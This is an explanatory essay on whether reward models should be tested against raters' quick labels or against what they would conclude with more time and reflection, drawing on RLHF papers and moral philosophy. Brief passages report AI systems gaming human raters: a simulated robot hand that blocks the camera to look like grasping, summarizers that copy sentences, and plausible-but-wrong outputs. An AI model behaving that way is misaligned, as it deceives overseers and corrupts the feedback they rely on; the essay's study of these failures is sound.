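# Should reward models be judged against what raters would conclude with more time, information and deliberation?

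## How reward models are tested against human ratings

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and another AI system's output, such as a question and a chatbot's answer, and returns a single score. The score should be higher the better people would rate the output. Developers train the reward model on people's comparisons of outputs, then use it in place of those people, who are too slow and expensive to judge every output needed to train the other system.

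The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People give feedback on a language model's outputs, developers fit a reward model to that feedback, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. A system can also write several answers to one prompt and show the user only the one the reward model scores highest. In both uses, an error in the reward model affects the answers users see, so developers test the reward model first.

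The usual test compares the reward model's scores with ratings people made in a few minutes, often with little evidence. A natural worry is that the model should instead match what the same people would conclude with more time, better evidence, more expertise, or a chance to think and talk it over.

### Collecting the ratings

Reward models are tested on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt, one of which a rater has marked as better. Researchers favored comparisons over absolute scores early on. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores to single outputs.

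Companies rarely publish how they collect comparisons between responses, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the chip company NVIDIA collected more than 40,000. Two different language models answered each prompt. Three to five people then independently rated the pair on a six-step scale, which ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other and had no option for a tie. They justified each rating in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use AI tools. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters needed a relevant degree to assess answers to science questions and software engineering experience to assess code.

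Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data. They dropped every pair that any rater had called invalid, kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. They averaged the remaining ratings. Pairs whose average was a tie stayed in the public release but not in the training data. Agreement in the final dataset is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues credit the cleaning for part of that, and they are almost certainly right, since it removed the ratings that disagreed most. It probably also removed many of the pairs on which a rater would have changed their mind after a second look.

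The time raters spend on each judgment varies widely. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters who compared long answers to deliberately hard questions took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes. *JudgmentBench* (2026) allowed annotators up to 20 minutes per evaluation and valued some of their time at $1,000 an hour. Its roughly 3,000 judgments cost an estimated $48,500, or about $16 each, a rate few projects can pay for hundreds of thousands of pairs.

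### From comparisons to scores

A rater says only that one output beat another. To turn many such verdicts into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write q for the prompt, a and b for the two outputs, and r(q, a) for the score that the reward model gives to output a. The probability that a rater picks a over b is then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(q, a) − r(q, b))))

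where e is the constant 2.718…. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If a scores one point higher it is 73%, and at three points it is 95%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each preference pair in the training data, the developers use the formula to compute the probability of the rater's actual choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and they adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.31 when the rater's choice scores one point higher than the other response and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. In the second case, the adjustment raises the score of the rater's choice and lowers the other one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers ignore the strength of the preference at this stage, so "much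 better" and "slightly better" count the same. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and what happens when someone uses it, rather than reading its scores as amounts of value.

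The formula also treats disagreement among raters as noise around a true score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that multiplies the score gap by a "rationality coefficient", written β. The rater nearly always picks the higher-scoring output when β is large and chooses almost at random when it is near zero. This reasonably describes a tired rater who makes random mistakes, which lower β but leave the order of the scores unchanged. It doesn't cover a group of tired raters who all lean toward the longer or more confident answer. The formula doesn't separate that lean from quality, so the fitted scores reflect both.

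### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Developers set some preference pairs aside before training. After training, the reward model scores both outputs in each of these pairs, and the pair counts as correct if the output the rater chose scores higher. The share of correct pairs is the model's accuracy. Guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by placing one good output among four, so that guessing gives 25%. Some newer reward models write out a verdict instead of a number and can favor whichever output comes first, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test on legal questions, shows them each pair in both orders and averages the results.

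Reward models typically fall well short of perfect agreement with human ratings. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models on pairs where a human voter had picked a clear winner. The proprietary model agreed with the voter on 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the subject, and the public one on 57% to 71%. Both did best on mathematics.

Reward models fall short of matching human ratings partly because the raters disagree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical ceiling for a model, and takes its own model's 65.7% as a sign that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. That ceiling looks too low. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two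 to one on the rest, so a model that always sided with the majority would match an individual expert about 86% of the time (57.8% plus two thirds of 42.2%). That is about 20 percentage points above the paper's model, so much of the remaining error could come from the model itself.

Held-out accuracy is also a weak check on the quality of the ratings. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in part of the training data. With 30% of the labels swapped, the smaller of their two models still scored above 61%, and it fell to chance only when they swapped half. Random errors largely cancel out over many pairs, but errors that raters share do not, and a model that learns them scores higher if the held-out ratings contain them too.

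Even an accurate reward model may not be useful for training. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers want a good chatbot, not a good classifier of preferences. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark track later performance, but picking the top scorer doesn't guarantee a good result after RLHF.

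### Why ratings stand in for an answer key

Reward models can be tested without relying on human taste when answers can be checked. A mathematical solution is right or wrong, and a program can check whether a text avoids the letter "u". *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a test suite, PPE, with one part made up of 16,000 pairs that people rated and another made up of pairs drawn from problems with known answers. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark around correctness, partly because preference ratings are subjective.

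Developers use human preferences mostly for tasks that have no answer key. Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can verify. Kaufmann and colleagues define the field they survey by the condition that human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. They also list other ways to evaluate a learned reward, such as training a system on it and measuring how well the system does by the true reward. That is possible in a simulated game where the programmer wrote down the true reward. No one has written down a true reward for the goldfish poems, so the rater's choice is the only available sign of what anyone wanted.

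Early papers acknowledged that agreement with human ratings can be weak evidence of a reward model's quality. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four outputs. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labelers they had hired only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where chance is 25%. On the summarization tasks, training against the labelers' choices produced models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The paper suggests that some labelers may have checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. The researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate such a model with the same pool of labelers, since a good result shows only that the model fits their ratings.

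A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explicitly defined the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", meaning the researchers' own. They hired labelers because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. After training and regular feedback, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). So even in this founding work, a label was useful as an estimate of the judgment a researcher would have made.

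### One model, many accuracies

Casper and colleagues model a rater's feedback as a function of the person, the example and random noise. The question in this report also depends on the conditions under which the rater judges. Let x be a preference pair, including its prompt, and let J(x, c) be the verdict on x under conditions c. These conditions are the rater's time, the available evidence and expertise, and the amount of reflection and discussion before the verdict. Reflection means that one person thinks further without new facts or other people. Discussion means that raters exchange reasons. Treating J(x, c) as one definite verdict is a simplification, since in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) people who repeated a comparison after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time.

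Raters' verdicts can depend on the evidence they are shown, as in a robot-hand experiment that Casper and colleagues recount. Raters watched flat video of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same to the raters as moving toward it. A second camera would presumably have changed their verdicts, even with the same raters and the same wish to see the object grasped.

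A quick label is J(x, c) under ordinary labeling conditions, with little time and no outside evidence. A considered label is an actual rating collected under better conditions. The line between the two is fuzzy, since NVIDIA's raters could search the web. An idealized judgment is the hypothetical verdict a rater would reach if certain stated limits on time, knowledge or reasoning were removed. The improvements that define it are called the idealizing conditions.

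A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it gives the higher score to the output given by J(x, c), so its accuracy depends on c. Suppose a model matches 80 of 100 quick labels, and considered labels differ from quick ones on 20 of the 100 pairs. The model's accuracy against the considered labels depends on how many of its 20 misses fall on the pairs whose labels changed. Each pair has only two possible winners, so on those pairs the model matches the considered label exactly when it missed the quick one.

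| The model's 20 misses | Matches on the 80 unchanged pairs | Matches on the 20 changed pairs | Accuracy against considered labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on unchanged pairs | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Independent of the changes | 64 | 4 | 68% |
| All on changed pairs | 80 | 20 | 100% |

The middle row is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. In general, the model's accuracy on considered labels is a − d + 2k, where a is its accuracy on quick labels, d is the share of pairs on which the two labels differ, and k is the share on which they differ and the model disagrees with the quick label. Here the accuracy on considered labels is 0.6 + 2k, with k anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

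The ranking of two models can also flip. A second model might match only 75 of the 100 quick labels, but have 15 of its 25 misses on the 20 pairs whose labels changed. It would then match 85% of the considered labels (0.75 − 0.20 + 0.30) and beat the first model if that one matches 68%.

A real model's accuracy against the labels raters would give under better conditions depends on why those labels differ from the quick ones. If quick raters make random errors, a model trained on many of their labels averages out some of the errors. Its disagreements with the quick labels then cluster on the pairs where the rater erred, and its accuracy moves toward 100%. If quick raters share a habit, such as trusting copied sentences, the model learns the habit and matches the quick label on exactly the pairs that better conditions would change, which moves its accuracy toward 60%.

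People who have thought about which c to use give three answers, and this arithmetic doesn't determine which is right. The first is to use the idealized judgment, which suits those who define alignment by what people would want on reflection, although nobody can observe that judgment directly. The second is to use the actual judgment, on the ground that a hypothetical verdict has no authority over people who gave a different one. The third is to correct only certain mistakes, such as the labels of raters who mistook a badly placed hand for a grasp, and to keep the label of a reader who simply prefers the first goldfish poem.

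## The case for the verdict people would reach after reflection

People can be wrong about what they want, and a system trained on their answers learns their errors too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), written by two researchers then at OpenAI, starts from this problem. It defines human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. Its starting plan for teaching an AI system these values is to learn from people's answers to a large number of questions, which is also the idea behind reward models.

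Irving and Askell give several reasons why direct answers can fail. People have biases, such as favoring their own group, and a direct question mostly gets a fast, intuitive response when the developer would like some slow deliberation too. People also lack knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice may depend on details of both medicine and law, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Finally, people have a limited capacity to think things through, so nobody can work out the best transit system for a city in an afternoon, even with all the facts.

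The fourth reason is that the correct answer can depend on the community. Their example is the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community the right thing may be to return at least half. A researcher could find that out by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking them how much most trustees do return. (Here the fault lies in the question as much as in the person answering it, and extra thinking time wouldn't fix it.)

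In all four cases, they hold that a right answer exists even if the person can't give it. So they imagine the person without the limits, with access to all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone who points out biases in a way that helps the person avoid them. Alignment would then mean matching "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". In the notation J(x, c), the standard is J(x, c*), where c* stands for conditions without those limits.

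The argument gets stronger as AI systems improve. Irving and Askell expect advanced systems to produce answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways people don't notice. These systems needn't intend to deceive anyone, because training on ratings may give them no notion of truth beyond which answers people call best. A reward model that learns such a mistake from quick raters can still do well on held-out pairs. It is wrong when measured against J(x, c*), but someone who treated quick labels as final would have to say nothing had gone wrong.

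They qualify this argument by quoting the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. They also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even at the end of reflection. In their sense, an aligned system must recognize when an answer is uncertain, then either choose actions that are acceptable whichever answer is right or put off the decision while people deliberate further. They admit that this doesn't help in an emergency, such as when a driver's brakes have failed. A standard reward model can't represent this kind of doubt well, because equal scores for two outputs could also mean that the outputs are equally good.

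### What the philosophers idealize

Philosophers defined the right and the good by the verdicts of hypothetical judges long before reward models existed. They disagree about who the judge is and which of the judge's qualities to improve.

In a 1952 paper, Roderick Firth argued that to call an act right is to say that any "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way. An encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, lists the observer's six traits: omniscience about nonmoral facts, omnipercipience (roughly, the ability to picture all those facts vividly), disinterestedness, dispassionateness, consistency, and normality in every other respect. Firth leaves moral facts out of the observer's omniscience because otherwise he'd be explaining "right" in terms of someone who already knows what is right. An observer with no stake in the matter seems a good judge of whether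 a chatbot's answer is fair to a third party, but it's much less clear why that observer should decide which goldfish poem is better for a particular reader.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls starts from judgments that real people make. He sets aside those made in the heat of the moment and keeps "considered judgments", the ones most likely to show a person's moral capacities without distortion. The person then looks for general principles that would account for these judgments and, where the two conflict, revises one or the other until they agree, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. In the wide version of the method, the person also weighs every set of principles they could plausibly accept, together with the philosophical arguments for each. According to the *Reflective Equilibrium* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the dominant method in moral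 and political philosophy.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of such an adjustment in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a child far away, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs, and if he had to give one up, it would be the last. He would do this without learning any new fact about the world. Irving and Askell use "reflective equilibrium" for something much stronger than Rawls does, since Rawls doesn't give anyone unlimited time or complete knowledge.

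Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), idealizes a single person's desires. He calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant available information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Nobody tells the person what to value, and any desire that survives counts as rational, however odd. Another of Carlsmith's characters shows why vividness might matter. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives, yet he leans toward buying a grand piano. He would want to donate if he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means.

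A person who knows everything may be a poor model for someone who doesn't, because they have no use for a map or a patient explanation. Peter Railton deals with this in "Moral Realism" (1986) by making the idealized person an advisor. He imagines a person, A, and A-plus, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no flaws in how he reasons from ends to means. Railton then asks what A-plus would want A to want if A-plus were to find himself in A's situation. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk is hard to digest, so Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear liquids.

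An expert rater could give one label when judging for themselves and another when advising someone who knows less. An accountant comparing two answers to a beginner's tax question may pick the terse one because it's correct and quick to read. If the developer asks which answer they'd want if they knew as little as the beginner, they may well pick the longer one. Developers who hire qualified raters, as NVIDIA did for science and code, get this second judgment only if they ask for it.

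Michael Smith also uses an advisor in *The Moral Problem* (1994), but his is fully rational, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and the ability to deliberate well. For Smith, deliberating well includes revising one's basic desires until they form a more coherent and unified set, whereas A-plus only has to reason well about means. Elsewhere Smith discusses a squash player who has just lost badly and is angry enough to hit his opponent. If the player were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk over to shake hands, but he would advise his angry self to leave the court. Smith also thinks all fully rational advisors would give the same advice to anyone in the same circumstances, which is a much stronger claim than Brandt or Railton needs.

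### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, worked out a version of this idea for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would differ so little from the real one that most people would simply say Fred wants box B.

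Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity, as the goal of a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want after several changes:

- They know more, like a Fred who knows where the diamond is.
- They think faster or better. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
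- They are closer to the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts others. The real cause is hatred, and Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he'd be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.
- They have "grown up farther together". People form their values around other people, so the AI shouldn't extrapolate each person as if they had made their decisions alone in a padded cell.

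The AI would also consider only the desires a person would want it to consider, and it could rewrite the whole procedure if people would want that.

The "coherent" part concerns agreement between people, but it isn't a majority vote, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain if they didn't get a banana but wouldn't want it if they did. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

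Distance is probably the most useful of these for reward models, because much of what better labeling conditions would change is only a short distance from raters' current views. A rater who learns that a citation is fake can change the label without becoming a different person. Yudkowsky thinks people who help one another should stay at short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. He would let an AI go further, but more readily to prevent things than to promote them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far-future selves would put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks that would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps a poor reason to fill our lives with them. When spread and muddle get too high, he thinks the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

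Working out what people would conclude after reflection may be more trouble than writing down some good values, but it can avoid building in the writers' mistakes. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, argues that if the ancient Greeks had been able to program a superintelligence, they would have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Present-day programmers have no guarantee that their own list would look better in a million years. Yudkowsky likewise writes in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the builders shouldn't impress their personal values on the AI. He wants it to combine the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species. Whoever writes the guidelines for a labeling project faces the same problem on a much smaller scale, since raters can apply a bad rule as faithfully as a good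 one.

### Christiano's indirect normativity

Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to do the extrapolating. The AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop training from human feedback, tried to write that step down in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that picks out what is valuable, instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano aimed only for a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it shouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any restrictions. He believed his was the first precise goal to meet that standard, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

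The steps come out in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal:

1. Collect detailed data about one person, such as brain scans. Let H be a mathematical model of that person's brain that explains the data.
2. Define T, an ideal computer with unlimited power. Nobody builds T or runs H on it. Both are pieces of mathematics.
3. Let H work with T. H could start by making a pleasant place to live, bring in simulated colleagues, and then spend as long as it takes to figure out what would be good.
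4. The process ends by producing a single number, U. The simulated people can use T to study the AI itself, so they can make U depend on how well they think the AI behaves.
5. Tell the AI to make U as high as possible. It can't run the computation, but it can reason about the likely result. It could infer that torturing people would lower U, for example, because people can infer that too.

Commenters raised many concerns. One worried that a person shut away for life with a single moral question might give the wrong answer out of spite. The reply was that the person could build good surroundings and find company, though their values might still change. Just discovering that they were hypothetical could change their views about how much hypothetical people matter.

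Another commenter objected to step 5. Suppose the developers define H using a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a scrambled code from which nobody can practically recover the original. The definition is still exact, but the AI can't work out from it that torture is bad. So an exact definition of the idealized judgment may not help in finding out what that judgment is. The AI would have to learn about people some other way, such as by asking them, much like a reward model trained on actual labels.

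Mitchell Porter objected in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* that the proposal hands the problem to simulated people without explaining how anyone extrapolates values. The objection is fair if the aim is a theory of human values, but it is weaker against a standard for judging AI outputs, because any standard based on what people would conclude has to leave the conclusions to them. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later reply evidently by Christiano himself, he plays down modeling a person shut in a box. He puts more weight on "explicit" extrapolation, which means looking at what a person would actually do in a favorable environment.

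Christiano gave a tidier definition in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A person has a few days to answer a question and can put any other question to an oracle. The oracle replies with whatever the same person would have answered to that question, given the same few days and the same oracle. Write O for the oracle's answers and R(O) for the answers the person gives with its help. The person's considered judgment is an O for which

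R(O) = O

so that further reflection changes nothing. A theorem of the mathematician Brouwer guarantees that at least one such O exists, as long as the answers can be partly random. To find out whether white can win a game of chess, the person asks the oracle about the position after each of white's possible moves. The oracle's answers depend on the same step one move later, and so on down to checkmate.

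Christiano points out that a stable answer isn't necessarily a good one. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first guess. An answer could also satisfy the equation by getting the person to repeat it in reply to every question. He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely and hopes that very close scrutiny of each step would catch milder ones.

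Christiano comes closest to describing a reward model in *Indirect decision theory*, also on Arbital, where he defines U′(a) as how good he would judge the action a to be after an idealized process of reflection. A chatbot's answer is an action, so U′ plays the same role as the reward model's score r(q, a), with the idealized judgment in place of the quick label. Christiano prefers scoring actions to scoring whole possible worlds, because people might have to become very different before they could judge a world. He adds that the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI, since a consequence the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice. Both points make the idealized standard seem more manageable for a system that scores one answer at a time.

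### Evidence of what people want, or what makes an output right

Defenders of the idealized judgment often conflate two claims. The evidence claim is that the right output is the one that serves what the rater already wants, whatever verdict they give, and that raters pick this output more often when they have more time, information and deliberation. Their verdicts under those conditions are therefore better evidence of what they want. The constitution claim is that the right output is, by definition, the one the rater would pick under ideal conditions.

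Carlsmith defines "idealizing subjectivism", his version of the constitution claim, as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes toward it after idealization. He calls the words "and because" essential. Without them, someone who believes in objective values could also accept the view, reasoning that a fully informed person would know what is objectively valuable.

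Fred's boxes show how the evidence claim can hold without the constitution claim. If Fred learned where the diamond was he would ask for box B, so his informed verdict is excellent evidence about which box he wants. But B is the right box because it contains the diamond and Fred wants the diamond. Suppose that the informed Fred would still point to A, through a slip of the hand. On the evidence claim, he has simply made a mistake. On the constitution claim A becomes the right box, unless the idealizing conditions rule out slips as well. A defender can certainly add that condition, but the obvious reason for adding it is that slips lead Fred away from the diamond, which is the evidence claim again. (The philosopher David Enoch has pressed a general challenge of this kind: why idealize at all, if there is nothing independent for the ideal judge to get right?)

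Firth and Smith hold versions of the constitution claim, but other writers are harder to classify. People usually read Railton as holding it too, but in "Moral Realism" he says that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and that these facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. Arbital uses a counting example that fits the evidence claim. A superintelligence could tell you how many grains of sand you would count on a beach if you knew everything it knew. You would learn the true number, but your brain doesn't determine how much sand there is. Yet the same entry identifies "right" with the result of extrapolating a person's present way of deciding. It fixes that meaning in advance, so a pill that made you want to murder people wouldn't make murder right.

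The constitution claim appeals to people because sometimes a person has no settled want for a better verdict to reveal. Carlsmith's Francene prefers a vacation in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays to trade tickets around the circle. If she thought about the money she was losing, she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last, but it would be strange to say she had wanted that ranking all along. Alfred, by contrast, has a definite want, for his new puppy to be happy, but he falsely believes the puppy has feelings when it is a simple robot. Carlsmith gives eight cases that make idealization attractive, including Giovanni's and Denny's, and thinks Alfred's is basically the only one that is straightforwardly a mistake about how to get what one already wants.

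Labeling work probably includes many more people like Alfred than that. If a rater definitely wants an accurate summary but overlooks an invented sentence, the rater has a false belief about the summary, and the evidence claim is enough to justify correcting the label. But that claim doesn't give the considered label any special authority. A fact-checker or a computer program may be more accurate than the rater, however long the rater thinks, and more time is worth paying for only while it makes the labels more accurate.

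A reader who forms a taste only while comparing the two goldfish poems is more like Francene. Such a reader may have no earlier preference for a slower verdict to uncover. Someone who wants to replace that reader's first choice with the one they'd make after a poetry course needs the constitution claim and a reason to let that course decide, since a different teacher might have led the reader to the other poem.

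## The case for actual judgments, and for correcting only some mistakes

When raters compare two answers, the developer can record who chose which answer, what instructions they had, how long they took and what reason they gave, and another lab can show the same pair to new raters. Neither is possible for the verdict a rater would have reached with unlimited time and knowledge. Developers who disagree about that verdict have no record to consult, and one who dislikes a label can always claim that the rater would eventually have changed their mind.

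A defender of idealized judgments could accept all of this, since the right standard may be hard to observe. An audit shows only what the rater chose, not whether it was a good choice. So the case for actual judgments needs a stronger claim, either that there is no idealized verdict to find or that it has no authority over someone who gave a different one. Even then, the argument doesn't favor quick labels over considered ones, which are actual judgments too. In the notation J(x, c), it rules out conditions that nobody could ever be in, but still allows conditions where the rater has an extra hour and a search engine.

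### The inner rational agent

Economists have had much the same argument about consumers. In one experiment, students put a median value of $3.12 on a coffee mug when they chose between the mug and money, but $7.12 when they were selling a mug they had just been given. Many behavioral economists treat choices like these as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this approach rests on a false picture of people.

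This is the rational agent in a psychological shell that Sugden warned against. The shell supposedly gives the agent bad information and botches its decisions. Economists use psychology to explain the shell, but they don't explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Slow, deliberate thinking is the obvious candidate, but Infante and his coauthors doubt that it can explain this, because psychologists describe it as mostly helping when fast thinking runs into trouble. There's no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete ranking on its own.

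They illustrate the problem with Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently, the cream cake or the fruit. The manager wants to arrange the counter to suit what Joe "really" prefers. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and every published fact, but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that may not settle which is better overall, since nobody has shown that there is a formula for weighing health against enjoyment. He also feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front. If reasoning can't settle the choice, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that pull, so his choice can depend on the display too. He could make up a fixed ranking and stick to it, but the manager would learn almost nothing about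 Joe from it.

A rater can be in Joe's position. If they pick whichever goldfish poem comes first, a developer can find that out by showing them the pair in both orders. The natural conclusion is that the rater has no preference between the poems. NVIDIA's raters couldn't report that, because their scale had no option for a tie.

Someone might reply that reflection would at least clear up the contradictions. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself. He faced two choices between gambles, which he later laid out as draws from 100 numbered lottery tickets:

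| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. His own theory of rational choice forbids that combination. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so they shouldn't affect his preference. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. So he asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

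Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what Savage did, but they don't think it uncovered a preference he had all along. He consulted a third inclination and followed it because he felt surer of it than of the other two. A different line of thought might have led him to give up Gamble 1 instead. Similarly, a rater who notices that their labels conflict can resolve the conflict by thinking it over, but the result may depend on which comparison they happened to trust.

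Some economists purify preferences with statistics instead of reflection. A doctor might have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. One proposal is to estimate how far the answers depart from the standard theory, for instance by giving small probabilities too much weight, and then remove the departures. Infante and colleagues question whether the patient made a mistake at all. People who have just heard that an outcome has a 1% chance know that it does, even if they don't treat it as the theory requires. Infante and colleagues would accept the same calculation if the doctor called it "regularisation", which means adjusting the data to fit a convenient model without claiming that the patient really held the adjusted preferences.

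This is a good description of what a reward model does. It gives each output a single score, so it imposes a ranking even on someone like Carlsmith's Francene, whose preferences among three cities are circular. A developer who estimates how much raters favor long answers and subtracts that from the scores is also regularizing. The subtraction would correct the raters only if they had wrongly taken length as a sign of something else they wanted, such as thoroughness.

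Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the guiding idea of purification without relying on an inner agent. The defense appeals to structural rationality, which is roughly a matter of whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. Francene's circle can then be called a defect without supposing that some hidden Francene never had it. But her rankings would fit together just as well with any of the three cities on top, so a developer who wanted to fix her labels would still have to ask her which label to change.

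The critique shows that there need not be a hidden ranking beneath inconsistent choices, though there may be one. Infante and colleagues also point out that purified preferences are usually wanted by an imagined planner trying to do people good. They would rather address citizens, who may know that their choices vary with the setting and still want officials to respect those choices. A chatbot's user could want the same from its developer.

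### Why idealize at all?

According to the inner-agent critique, the idealized verdict may not exist. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what reason anyone could have to prefer it even if it does. His main example is a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to charge the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and a failing battery would be no problem.

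Giving raters more time and evidence likewise makes sense if there is an independent fact for them to get right. But someone who holds the constitution claim, that an output is right because the rater would pick it under ideal conditions, can't appeal to such a fact. Enoch thinks the natural starting point for that person is whatever people actually want. That leads to absurd results, since people want many things that turn out badly for them. Idealized wants give better results, but Enoch thinks the obvious reason for using them assumes that wants track an independent fact after all.

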